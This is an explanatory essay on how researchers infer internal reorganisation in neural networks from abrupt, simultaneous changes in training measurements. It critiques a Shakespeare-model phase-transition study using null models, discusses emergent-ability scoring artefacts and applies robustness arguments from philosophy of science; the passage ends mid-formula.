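# Inferring internal change in neural networks from simultaneous changes during training

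## What is measured during training and what is inferred from it

A neural network acquires its abilities through training, a long automatic process, instead of having them written by programmers. Researchers take measurements during training. Often several of these change abruptly at about the same time, and the researchers conclude that the network has reorganised internally. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) bases that conclusion on statistics of the text that small models generate. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) interprets one model's training as a phase transition, based on two quantities calculated from the model's internal states. In this literature, "phase transition" usually means only an abrupt change during training, but physicists define the term more strictly.

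Judging such a conclusion takes some knowledge of what training consists of, and of what else can make two curves jump at once.

### How a network trains

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Most of this research concerns language models, which take text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and give a probability to every token that could come next. The weights start random. At each step of training, a program runs the network on a batch of text, compares the probabilities with the tokens that actually followed, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), an interview with the researcher Naomi Saphra, puts the total at trillions of tiny adjustments.

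Training lowers the loss. For a single token, the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that actually appeared. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, about 0.69 if it was 1/2, and about 4.6 if it was 1/100. The learning rate controls how much the weights change at each step. Engineers usually set a schedule that raises it gradually at the start (warm-up) and lowers it later (annealing).

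Researchers take measurements on a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Runs that differ only in their seeds repeat the same experiment, but they do not always give the same results. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that researchers who average over seeds assume, often without noticing, that the differences between runs are noise rather than something to explain.

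Nearly all the language models in question are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, its activations, for every token position, and updates the lists layer by layer. Part of the updating falls to attention heads, components that carry information from one position to another. For each position $t$ a head forms a "query" vector $q_t$, and for each position $s$ that it can draw on, a "key" vector $k_s$. The attention from $t$ to $s$ is

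$$a(t,s) = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_r \exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The attention values from one position add up to 1, and the head brings in information from the other positions in those proportions. Every head then adds its contribution to a shared running total. This makes transformers comparatively easy to take apart, as Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks.

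### What the probes read

"Probe" can mean any quantity that researchers measure at successive checkpoints, but many of them use the word only for a small classifier trained on activations, which is better called a trained classifier probe.

Some probes, including the loss, measure only the network's outputs. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words. One of their probes was a grammar test that used pairs of sentences, one correct and one containing an error, and measured how often BERT rated the correct one as more likely.

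Other probes use activations or attention patterns recorded while the network processes a text. For each word, Chen and colleagues also checked whether a head attended most strongly to the word's grammatical parent (for an adjective, the noun it modifies). Song and colleagues compute one of their two quantities, $(\operatorname{tr} C)^2/\operatorname{tr} C^2$, from the covariance matrix $C$ of the activations within one document. This quantity equals $k$ if the activations vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others, so it works as a count of the directions in use.

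Researchers can also measure the weights directly, without running the network on any text. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) tracks simple statistics of the weights, such as means and variances, throughout training runs with different seeds.

Finally, a probe can measure how the loss changes as the weights move away from their current values. One such measure is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which gives the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upwards most sharply. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) use curvature to study how close large training runs come to instability. Another measure is the local learning coefficient, which describes how many ways the weights can vary near their current values without raising the loss.

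All these measurements depend on the same weights, so a single change in the network can affect them all. But agreement between a grammar test and a weight statistic is stronger evidence than agreement between two grammar tests, because a flaw in the test sentences cannot affect the weights. Researchers call evidence convergent when it comes from measurements that agree but could have gone wrong in different ways.

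### Four claims about one jump

The rest of the argument uses an invented example. A small language model trains on computer code for 5,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 100 steps. One curve shows the share of closing brackets that the model predicts correctly, which is 20% at step 800, 22% at step 900, 70% at step 1,000, 85% at step 1,100, and 90% at the end. The other curve shows how strongly a single attention head, head 5, attends to the matching opening bracket from the position where a closing bracket is due. This value jumps from 0.05 to 0.60 between steps 900 and 1,000.

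A researcher could make any of these claims, in increasing order of strength:

1. The two curves changed together.
2. Something inside the network changed, so that it now closes brackets in a different way.
3. Head 5 changed, and head 5 produces the correct brackets.
4. The formation of head 5's attention pattern caused the network to learn to close brackets.

Even the claim that the curves changed together requires a stated rule for the onset, the checkpoint at which the abrupt change begins. Chen and colleagues place it where the slope of a curve $f$ increases most, at the $t$ that maximises $[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]$. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, take the first checkpoint at which the curve exceeds a threshold. On the bracket curve, with $\Delta$ = 100 steps, the slope rule gives step 900 (a gain of 48 points follows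 a gain of 2), while a threshold of 50% gives step 1,000. Using one rule for the brackets and the other for head 5 would therefore produce a false delay. Checkpoints must also be close together. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, caution that co-occurrence is weaker evidence when a run has only 15 checkpoints.

The weights change at every training step, so the claim that something inside the network changed is informative only if it means internal reorganisation, a change in which components do a computation or in how they do it. An output curve cannot establish that. A capability can appear suddenly while the mechanism behind it develops gradually, and Barez and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which a capability stays constant while different components take over the computation. Supporting the claim therefore requires probing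 the internals and comparing the results with a null model, a simple process without the claimed reorganisation, to find out how far the probe measurements would have jumped anyway.

To say that head 5 produces the correct brackets is to say what would happen without head 5, and no amount of watching settles that. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply a scheme from Judea Pearl's work on causation here: observations support statements about association, and a statement about the effect of a change requires somebody to make the change. The usual method is ablation, which means removing or disabling a component and measuring the effect. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as

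$$1 - \frac{\text{performance with the component ablated}}{\text{performance of the intact model}}.$$

If bracket accuracy falls from 90% to 36% without head 5, the score is 1 − 36/90 = 0.6. This figure means little alone, because almost any damage may make a network worse at brackets. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend comparing it with the effect of ablating random components of the same size, and measuring the effect on unrelated behaviours. They also recommend neutralising everything except the component to see how much of the behaviour remains. Even a clean result holds only for the inputs tested and, as they stress, does not show that head 5 is the only mechanism.

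The claim about formation concerns the network's history, so an ablation at step 5,000 cannot test it, however large the effect. Testing it requires a training-time intervention, in which researchers change part of the network, or hold it fixed, while the network learns.

### Other reasons for a simultaneous jump

Until somebody intervenes, several other explanations fit the two curves equally well.

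One possible explanation for a match in timing is chance. Training curves are rarely smooth. If the bracket model has 48 heads, and the attention of each shifts abruptly a few times in 5,000 steps, at least one head may well shift near step 1,000 by coincidence. A researcher searching for a match could have found head 5 this way. Training with new seeds provides a check, but only if the researcher fixes the rule for choosing the head beforehand. Otherwise, any of the 48 heads in each new run could match by chance.

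Measurements can also jump together because they use the same test data. Suppose the evaluation program switches at step 1,000 to a test file in which matching brackets are closer together. Accuracy and attention to the opening bracket both rise, even though the network has barely changed since step 900. Some measurements are also calculated from the same outputs. For example, the loss on closing brackets depends on the same probabilities that determine accuracy, so a sudden change in that loss would add almost no evidence beyond the jump in accuracy.

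Changes that appear together at step 1,000 may also have an outside trigger, such as a scheduled cut in the learning rate. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024) gives a formula for the sharper fall in loss that comes with annealing. Curvature measurements depend on the schedule even more directly. In the simplest form of training, which uses all the data at every step, the largest Hessian eigenvalue, a measure of curvature, tends to rise until it hovers near $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, as Cai and colleagues recount. Halving $\eta$ doubles that level, and the curvature can rise towards it without any component taking on a new function.

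Olsson and colleagues checked that the abrupt change they observed did not coincide with a scheduled change in learning rate, warm-up or weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero). A stronger test is to change the schedule and see which jumps move with it. *Support Before Frequency in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) includes such a test on a network that generates sequences of tokens. Adding 384 steps of warm-up delayed the network's learning of which tokens were possible, but did not shift the curves for how frequent the tokens were by the same amount. The changes still happened in the same order. At least in the single seed tried, the schedule therefore affected the timing, but not equally for every curve.

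A common cause is harder to exclude. For example, around step 1,000, an early layer of the bracket model might start to record how many brackets are open at each position. Head 5 could use this record to find the opening bracket, while another component used it to predict the closing one. Both curves would jump, although neither change caused the other. Olsson and colleagues raise this possibility against their own account of induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. They suggest that the network may learn at that moment to combine components across layers, which would enable both induction heads and other mechanisms.

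Head 5's pattern may also be a side effect with no function. If so, learning to close brackets changes the activations in a way that happens to make head 5 attend to opening brackets, but no later component uses the head's output. Because the link between the two curves is real, it can recur under every seed, so repeating the training run will not show that the pattern has no function. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Saphra compared such side effects to junk DNA and distinguished them from vestigial structures, which, like the human tailbone, once had a use.

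### What a network uses and what it needed in order to learn

With an ablation of the finished bracket model, a researcher finds out whether the model uses head 5 now. To find out whether it needed head 5's pattern in order to learn, the researcher trains the model again from the same seed and adds a penalty to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum a(t,s),$$

where the sum runs over each place $t$ at which a closing bracket is due and its matching opening bracket $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum has to cover all the heads, or another head may simply form the pattern instead. Chen and colleagues used a penalty of this type against grammatical attention. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture before training instead, to make induction heads easier to form. A third design, the forked run, starts several continuations from one checkpoint and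 varies a single factor between them.

The two tests can disagree in either direction. Removing head 5 at step 5,000 may stop the model from closing brackets correctly, even though a model trained under the penalty learns to close them just as well using other components. Or removing the head may do no harm, even though the penalised model never learns to close brackets, because the original model needed head 5's pattern to learn the skill and later components then replaced it.

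Chen and colleagues describe a further weakness of ablation, which is that a component can look essential merely because removing it disrupts others it is entangled with. Penalties also have side effects, and their timing matters. Some neurons in image classifiers respond strongly to one class of picture, such as cats. In the Quanta Magazine interview, Saphra says that networks perform better when researchers prevent such neurons from developing, and Biderman and colleagues call them a vestigial remnant of early training. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that a strong penalty on selectivity from the start of training lowered accuracy throughout. Differences in the strength and timing of the penalties may explain the discrepancy. Either way, a structure that a finished network can do without may still have mattered while the network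 was learning.

Aoyama and Wilcox used both tests to study how well a language model's word-by-word predictions account for human reading times. The fit improves early in training, peaks and then often declines. On most of their reading data, the peak coincides with the rapid formation of specialised attention heads, an observation they call "still correlational". They then switched off heads one at a time, in five models at five checkpoints each. No correlation between a head's specialisation and the effect of removing it remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Penalising the specialised patterns while training two-layer models partly or completely prevented the decline at this transition, although the penalty on copying worsened the fit on some of the reading data. They conclude that the transition harms the fit by changing what the model learns afterwards, and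 that the heads do not cause the harm directly. The support for this is moderate, since some decline remained under the penalties, and they acknowledge that they may not have suppressed the whole transition.

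## Simultaneous changes in the text of a small Shakespeare model

Researchers comparing language models of different sizes had reported that some abilities appear suddenly in the larger ones. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Noah Hong and Tao Hong looked for similarly sudden changes during the training of a single small model.

### The experiment and its probes

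Their model is a transformer with about 3.6 million weights, arranged in eight layers with six attention heads. Its tokens are single characters, so it has to learn to spell. Hong and Hong trained it on Tiny Shakespeare, a file of about 1.1 million characters, in five runs with different seeds. Each run lasted 600 epochs. (An epoch is normally one pass through all the data, but the paper uses "epoch" and "step" for the same axis.)

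At each checkpoint, the model generated 30,000 characters. Hong and Hong split this text into words at spaces and punctuation, and labelled a word correct if it occurs in the training file. "You" is correct, while fragments such as "th" and "yo" are incorrect.

Three of their probes are simple: the number of different correct words, the number of different incorrect words, and the average length of the correct words. For two further probes they cut the text into consecutive windows of 21 words and counted the correct words in each. The index of dispersion is

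$$D = \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of these counts and $\sigma^2$ is their variance. If four windows contain 4, 6, 5 and 5 correct words, the mean is 5, the variance is 0.5 and $D$ is 0.1. If they contain 0, 10, 0 and 10, the mean is still 5, but the variance is 25 and $D$ is 5.

Hong and Hong compare the counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent rare events fall into an interval. Its variance equals its mean, so $D = 1$. They interpret a value near 1 as randomness, a lower value as hidden regularity and a higher value as clustering. The last probe, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the whole distribution of counts is from a Poisson distribution with the same mean:

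$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_n \hat p(n)\,\ln\frac{\hat p(n)}{P(n)}.$$

Here $\hat p(n)$ is the share of windows with $n$ correct words and $P(n)$ is the Poisson probability of $n$. The result is in nats and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Hong and Hong calculate $D$ and the KL divergence for incorrect words in the same way.

The training and validation losses fall smoothly, but Hong and Hong report cusps in two text statistics, $D$ and the KL divergence, at epochs 230–250. For correct words, $D$ starts near 1, returns briefly towards 1 at the cusp and then settles below 1, while the KL divergence rises sharply and stays high. For incorrect words, $D$ rises from a low value to near 1, and the KL divergence falls from a high value to almost zero. The average length of correct words grows from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of different incorrect words peaks near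 step 250 and then collapses.

### The case for an internal reorganisation

From these changes Hong and Hong infer a "genuine internal reorganization" of the network. Their main argument is that the probes measure different properties of the text. $D$ depends only on the mean and variance of the counts, the KL divergence depends on the whole distribution, and word length depends on spelling. They argue that if one of these statistics were misleading, the others would not all be misleading at the same moment. They also report the pattern in all five runs.

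The smooth loss does not count against their view, because the loss averages over every character and a sudden improvement on a few of them may not show in the average. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) developed a method that splits changes in the loss by direction in weight space, then groups examples whose loss changed in similar ways. In arithmetic and English models, they found groups that the model learned abruptly while its overall loss fell smoothly. Hong and Hong's decision to look beyond the loss curve was therefore reasonable.

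Hong and Hong add that the model gets worse before it gets better. They compare this to a first-order phase transition, in which a physical system has to cross a barrier between two stable states. Their main evidence is the peak in the number of different incorrect words, but this number measures the variety of errors, not their frequency. A model that writes "th" a thousand times makes more errors than one that writes 200 different misspellings once each, but adds only one word to the count. Two gradual trends can also make the variety of errors rise and then fall without any barrier. As a model learns to write longer strings, many more misspellings become possible (there are 676 two-letter strings but 17,576 three-letter ones), and as its spelling improves, fewer of its words are misspelt.

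None of the measurements comes from inside the network. Hong and Hong calculate $D$ and the KL divergence from generated text, although they sometimes describe both as internal measures. They acknowledge this limitation and leave open whether the statistics correspond to changes in activations or attention. They also leave to future work the tests that would show a phase transition in the physical sense.

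### What independent words would produce

A null model original to this report assumes that each generated word is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, and that only $p$ rises during training.

The number of correct words in a window of 21 then follows a binomial distribution, not a Poisson distribution. The Poisson distribution has no upper limit and approximates the binomial well only when $p$ is small. The binomial distribution has mean $21p$ and variance $21p(1-p)$, so for correct words

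$$D_{\text{correct}} = \frac{21p(1-p)}{21p} = 1-p.$$

The numbers of correct and incorrect words in a window always add up to 21, so their variances are equal. The mean number of incorrect words is $21(1-p)$, which gives $D_{\text{incorrect}} = p$. The table shows the resulting values, with the KL divergences computed exactly by summing over all possible counts.

| Share of correct words, $p$ | $D$, correct | $D$, incorrect | KL, correct (nats) | KL, incorrect (nats) |
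|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.748 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.748 | 0.003 |

As $p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, correct words go from nearly Poisson to strongly sub-Poisson ($D$ well below 1), and incorrect words do the reverse. The KL divergence rises for correct words and falls almost to zero for incorrect ones. Hong and Hong describe the same exchange, which they call the dispersion flip, and treat it as the statistical signature of the transition. In the null model, a higher share of correct words is enough to produce it.

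The null model also changes how to interpret the histograms. At step 0, the counts of incorrect words have a narrow distribution, which Hong and Hong attribute to repeated fragments. But if nearly every word is incorrect, nearly every window contains 20 or 21 incorrect words, and the distribution is narrow even if no fragment repeats. If 90% of words are correct, random placement gives a $D$ of 0.1, so the low $D$ of correct words at the end of training does not show that the model spaces them evenly.

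Part of this result holds even if the words are not independent. Because the two variances are always equal,

$$\frac{D_{\text{correct}}}{D_{\text{incorrect}}} = \frac{\mu_{\text{incorrect}}}{\mu_{\text{correct}}}.$$

The two dispersion curves must therefore cross when exactly half of the words are correct, whatever happens inside the network. The snapshots of frequent words are consistent with such a crossing, since errors outnumber correct words at step 150 and are rare by step 350.

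The KL divergence adds little evidence independent of $D$. For counts of this kind it is close to $\tfrac12(D - 1 - \ln D)$, which gives 0.003, 0.10 and 0.70 nats for correct words, near the exact values in the table. A smooth rise in $p$ therefore changes $D$ and the KL divergence together. The KL divergence also rises faster as $p$ grows, with most of its increase coming after $p$ passes 0.5.

### The brief return towards 1

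The simple null model does not explain why $D$ for correct words returns towards 1 in the middle of training, because $1-p$ only falls if $p$ only rises.

One possible explanation is that the model spells better in some passages than in others. Suppose that in half of the windows each word is correct with probability 0.4, and in the other half with probability 0.6. The overall share of correct words is 0.5, but the difference between windows adds to the variance. If $\bar p$ is the average of $p$ across windows and $V$ is its variance,

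$$D_{\text{correct}} = (1-\bar p) + \frac{20V}{\bar p}.$$

With $\bar p = 0.5$ and $V = 0.01$, the result is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, compared with 0.5 if every window had the same $p$. An average correlation of 0.04 between the words in a window has the same effect. Such a correlation is plausible because the model continues its own text, so one misspelling may lead to another. Windows can also differ most in the middle of training, since nearly all of them look alike when 2% or 98% of the words are correct.

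If a word and the space after it take four characters on average, 30,000 characters contain about 350 windows. The standard error of $D$ in one run is then about 8% of its value, so a single run can barely distinguish a $D$ of 0.9 from a $D$ of 1.

The KL divergence is harder to explain. Hong and Hong write in their summary that it peaks while $D$ is back near 1. But in the example with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, it is only 0.017 nats, well below the 0.099 for a uniform 0.5, because the extra variance brings the distribution closer to Poisson. A true peak would require counts with roughly the variance of a Poisson distribution but a very different shape, which repetitive text could produce. If windows alternate between 7 and 13 correct words, $D$ is 0.9 and the KL divergence is 1.82 nats. A real reorganisation might also produce such counts, and the published statistics are not enough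 to distinguish the two explanations.

The null model also does not explain why $p$ rises when it does, or how fast. An internal reorganisation could be the cause, but $D$ and the KL divergence for both kinds of word would then largely reflect the same change, an increase in the share of words that are correct. The paper does not plot that share over training.

Two checks would need no new training. The first is to add $D_{\text{correct}}$ and $D_{\text{incorrect}}$ at each checkpoint. Their sum is always 1 in the null model, so any excess over 1 measures how strongly correct words cluster. The second is to shuffle the words of each generated text and recalculate the statistics. Shuffling preserves the share of correct words but destroys their arrangement, so a cusp that remains after shuffling is not evidence about how the model arranges its words.

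### When the change happened

The argument also depends on the probes changing at the same time. Hong and Hong repeatedly place the change at epochs 230–250, but several of their own descriptions do not fit:

| Observation | Time given |
|---|---|
| Cusps in $D$ and KL divergence | 230–250 |
| Peak in the number of different incorrect words | near 250 |
| Fast growth in the number of different correct words | 250–400 |
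| Histograms still "approaching transition" | 300 |
| Snapshot said to match the cusps "precisely" | 350 |

According to the captions, correct words are still scattered and near-Poisson at step 300, and incorrect words are still sub-Poisson. According to the summary of results, however, the model settles into the new regime after step 250. Correct words also have a higher $D$ at step 300, which by the ratio above means that errors still outnumber them. Hong and Hong present the snapshot at step 350 as matching the cusps, but it comes 100 steps after the band in which they locate the cusps.

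A band that includes all these observations runs from 230 to 400 and covers 28% of the run, whereas the stated band covers about 3%. Changes are much more likely to fall within the wider band by chance, so their agreement is much weaker evidence.

The paper does not define when a change begins or give the spacing of the checkpoints. Its curves for $D$ and the KL divergence are averages over the five runs. If one run changed at 200 and another at 300, the average would blur both changes, and a reader could not tell whether the probes moved together within each run. Separate curves for each run, with one onset rule for all the probes, would settle this. The methods section does not describe the learning-rate schedule, so the end of a warm-up could have triggered the changes.

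### Smooth improvement and all-or-nothing scores

Hong and Hong chose their probes with an objection to earlier research in mind. Jason Wei and colleagues reported in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that such a jump can come from the way researchers score the answers.

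Their explanation starts from a loss that falls smoothly as models grow. The probability of a correct token is then $p = e^{-\text{loss}}$, which rises smoothly too. Suppose that an answer has $L$ tokens and earns a point only if all of them are correct. If the tokens are independent, the score is

$$\text{exact match} = p^L.$$

For an answer of five tokens, raising the accuracy per token, $p$, from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises the score from 3% to 17% to 59%. For ten tokens, the scores are 0.1%, 2.8% and 35%. The score for the longer answer starts near zero and then rises rapidly, although $p$ rises in equal steps. The expected number of wrong tokens, about $L(1-p)$, also changes in equal steps, falling from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5 for five tokens.

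Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models of the GPT-3 family, which had seemed to acquire arithmetic abruptly. They kept the models' answers to multiplication and addition problems and changed only the scoring. The number of edits needed to correct an answer fell smoothly as the models got larger. When they generated more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance, so its apparent score of zero had come from too small a test. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the reported jumps occurred under two all-or-nothing scores. They also created a jump on purpose by taking networks that compress and reconstruct images, whose error falls smoothly as they get larger, and counting only the images with an error below a cutoff.

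Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent, and they do not claim that every jump is an artefact. Some later results suggest that a few jumps are not artefacts. Wei and colleagues had already found that performance on three BIG-Bench tasks still jumped under scores that give partial credit. That check was weak, however, because two scores of this type, BLEU and a version of ROUGE, can themselves change sharply when the error rate changes slightly, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations.

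Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, offer a better answer. They followed three models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights through training and plotted their test results against their training loss. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, accuracy stayed at the 25% expected from guessing until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then began to climb. The probability that the models gave to the correct option, a continuous measure, began to rise at the same point. The Brier score, a squared error over all the options, improved earlier, but until that point it was no better than the score of a model that gives all four options equal probability. All-or-nothing scoring alone therefore does not explain the turning point. However, the climb was gradual, and Du and colleagues did not examine what changed inside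 the models.

Differences between seeds are another kind of evidence. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained to add numbers fall into separate clusters, depending on the seed. The clusters remain when the models are scored on a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token of the answer. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. They consider it an open question which of the remaining jumps in behaviour reflect a change in the network's mechanisms.

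### Whether the Shakespeare statistics escape the objection

Hong and Hong answer the objection by pointing out that $D$ and the KL divergence are continuous. Both can take a wide range of values, but they are calculated from counts of words scored as either correct or incorrect. A word with five right letters and one wrong one usually counts as incorrect, just like a random string.

The effect resembles that of exact-match scoring. If the model gets each letter right with probability $a$, it gets a word of $L$ letters right with probability about $a^L$. When $a$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the success rate rises from 13% to 51% for three-letter words and from 2% to 26% for six-letter words. The average length of correct words also rises, because longer words gain proportionally more. For example, if half of the words that a model attempts have two letters and half have five, the average correct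 word grows from 2.3 to 3.3 letters as $a$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The model could produce this increase without any change in the words it attempts. If the objection is right, we would expect word statistics to change rapidly while the loss changes smoothly.

If $a$ rises gradually, $a^L$ rises faster but still without a corner, so this effect would not explain a real cusp within 20 epochs. One possible explanation for such a cusp is the way the model's text was generated.

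Hong and Hong describe their decoding, the rule for choosing each next character, as "temperature T=1.0, greedy top-1", but these are two different rules. Sampling at temperature 1 draws the next character at random according to the model's probabilities. Greedy top-1 decoding always takes the most likely character, so the temperature has no effect.

If the program drew characters at random according to the model's probabilities, a gradual change in those probabilities would change the text gradually. Suppose that after "yo" the model gives "u" a probability of 0.48 and a space 0.50, and that a little later these two values are swapped. Random drawing would then produce "you" slightly more often than before. Under greedy decoding, the model would write "yo" every time in that context before the swap and "you" every time after it. Hong and Hong present the sharp rise of "you" and the decline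 of "yo" as evidence that fragments fuse into words, but under greedy decoding a change of two percentage points could be enough to produce both.

Across a large and varied text, such switches would happen at different times and partly average out. But greedy text tends to repeat itself. This model's context is at most 128 characters, so if it always takes the top character, the text must loop once a stretch of 128 characters repeats. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that open models produce coherent text only in a narrow range of temperatures, between repetition and incoherence. In a loop of a few words, one switched character can change most of the sample, which changes the word counts, the average length and $D$ at the same checkpoint. Repetition could also produce the odd combination of a $D$ near 1 and a high KL divergence.

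The reported results do not show whether the text was generated by greedy decoding or random sampling. Repeated fragments such as "th, th, th" suggest greedy decoding, while a steadily growing vocabulary suggests random sampling. If decoding was greedy, the objection applies in full, because a threshold acts on every character before any statistic is calculated. With random sampling, the text follows the probabilities smoothly, so the objection applies only to the labelling of whole words, which still exaggerates the speed of the change.

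Researchers could test this directly, without generating text, by measuring the model's predictions on passages of Shakespeare it did not train on. At each checkpoint, they would record the probability it gives to the correct next letter, such as "u" after "yo". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, similarly recommends replacing exact match with a continuous score and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump. If the probabilities rose gradually in each run, the cusps would be a feature only of the generated text. If many of the probabilities jumped together, the model's predictions did change abruptly.

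Even that would not identify what changed inside the model. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared over 1,400 checkpoints of transformers and two other designs, Mamba and RWKV, which carry information along a text without attention heads. The behaviour of all three changed in very similar ways during training, so models with different internal components can go through the same stages in their outputs.

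## How much agreement between measurements proves

Hong and Hong argued mainly that several statistics of their model's text would not all be misleading at the same moment. Scientists in many fields argue this way, and philosophers of science have tried to work out the conditions under which the argument succeeds. Those conditions lead to some simple calculations of how much evidence a set of matching curves adds to that from a single curve.

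### What makes agreement count

The philosopher William Wimsatt gave the classic account in a 1981 essay, which Soler, Trizio and colleagues (2012) reprinted in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science*. Wimsatt calls a result robust if several methods that are at least partly independent all produce it. If $m$ methods fail independently, each with probability $p_0$, the probability that they all fail is $p_0^m$. For example, four independent methods that each fail 20% of the time will all fail 0.16% of the time.

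A shared flaw removes most of the benefit of using several methods. Suppose the chance that four methods are all wrong is 0.0016 without a shared flaw, but there is also a 5% chance that a flaw in the test data makes all four wrong. The probability that all four are wrong is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0016, or about 5.2%. Adding more methods that use the same data cannot bring it below 5%.

Wimsatt's example of false robustness comes from biology. Twelve mathematical models examined whether natural selection acts on whole groups as well as on individuals, and almost all implied that group selection rarely matters. Michael Wade then bred flour beetles and found that group selection could overpower individual selection. When he went back to the models, he found five unrealistic assumptions that many of them shared, each of which weakened group selection. Every model made at least three of the five.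 Some of the modelers were sympathetic to group selection, so their opinions do not explain the agreement.

Any two methods share some assumptions, so no two are fully independent. Jacob Stegenga, in a chapter for Soler and colleagues, suggests that only the doubtful assumptions need to differ. A randomised medical trial may give a sound result that does not apply to ordinary patients, while an observational study of ordinary patients may suffer from biased selection. If the two agree, a single error is unlikely to explain both results. Stegenga concedes that there is no general rule for identifying the doubtful assumptions, so researchers must find them case by case. Stegenga and Menon add in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that using different materials or theories is not enough for a robustness argument. They distinguish this kind of independence from probabilistic independence.

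Stegenga's larger complaint is that different kinds of evidence usually disagree. Clinicians who had watched many influenza outbreaks thought that the virus spread by close contact, while mathematical models and some animal experiments suggested that it travelled through the air. Appealing to robustness does not help decide between them. It can also make past science look tidier than it was, because agreement is easier to see in retrospect. Measurements of neural networks disagree too, as two common measures of the shape of the loss do in a later case.

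In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Jonah Schupbach judges agreeing measurements by whether they eliminate rival explanations, rather than by whether they are independent. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water, and he later saw the same motion with pollen from other plants and with powdered minerals. These experiments had nearly everything in common, so a fault in one would have cast doubt on the others. Schupbach still finds them convincing because each one eliminated a rival explanation. The minerals, for example, ruled out the idea that a vital force in living matter caused the motion. A new measurement strengthens the case for a hypothesis if the hypothesis strongly predicts the result and a rival that hasn't been ruled out predicts the opposite.

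Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts this account for some experiments but disputes that it covers most cases of agreement among theoretical models. A fact about the world cannot by itself explain what happens inside a theoretical model. Harris's objection does not apply to probes of a real network, since these are measurements, but it would apply to several simplified theories of training that all predict a transition.

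Schupbach's condition helps choose the next measurement for the invented bracket model. If the evaluation program may have switched test files at step 1,000, a fifth accuracy score from the same files can't rule out the switch as the cause of the jump. Running every checkpoint on one fixed file would test that explanation, because the jump should disappear if the switch caused it and remain if the network changed.

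### The odds after several jumps

Bayes' rule shows how much each probe contributes. Let "artefact" stand for any explanation of the jumps without an internal reorganisation. Then

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{jumps} \mid \text{reorganisation})}{P(\text{jumps} \mid \text{artefact})}.$$

Suppose a probe jumps with probability 0.6 if the network reorganised and 0.2 if it did not. A jump is three times as likely under reorganisation, so it multiplies the odds of reorganisation by 3. If four independent probes all jump, they multiply the odds by $3^4 = 81$. A researcher who started with odds of 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%) ends with 81 to 4, or 95%. But if the four probes are copies of one another, the last three add no evidence, and the odds rise only to 3 to 4, or 43%.

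Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the probes are independent within each hypothesis. Among networks that did not reorganise, for example, a jump in one probe must not make a jump in another more likely. Otherwise the correct ratio can be very different from the product. Suppose two probes have the probabilities above, but an artefact always moves both or neither, while a reorganisation moves both 20% of the time and exactly one the rest of the time. The probability of a double jump is then 0.2 under either hypothesis, so seeing one leaves the odds unchanged, even though each jump alone would triple them.

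Most sets of probes lie somewhere between copies and full independence. A rough guide is the effective number of probes,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r},$$

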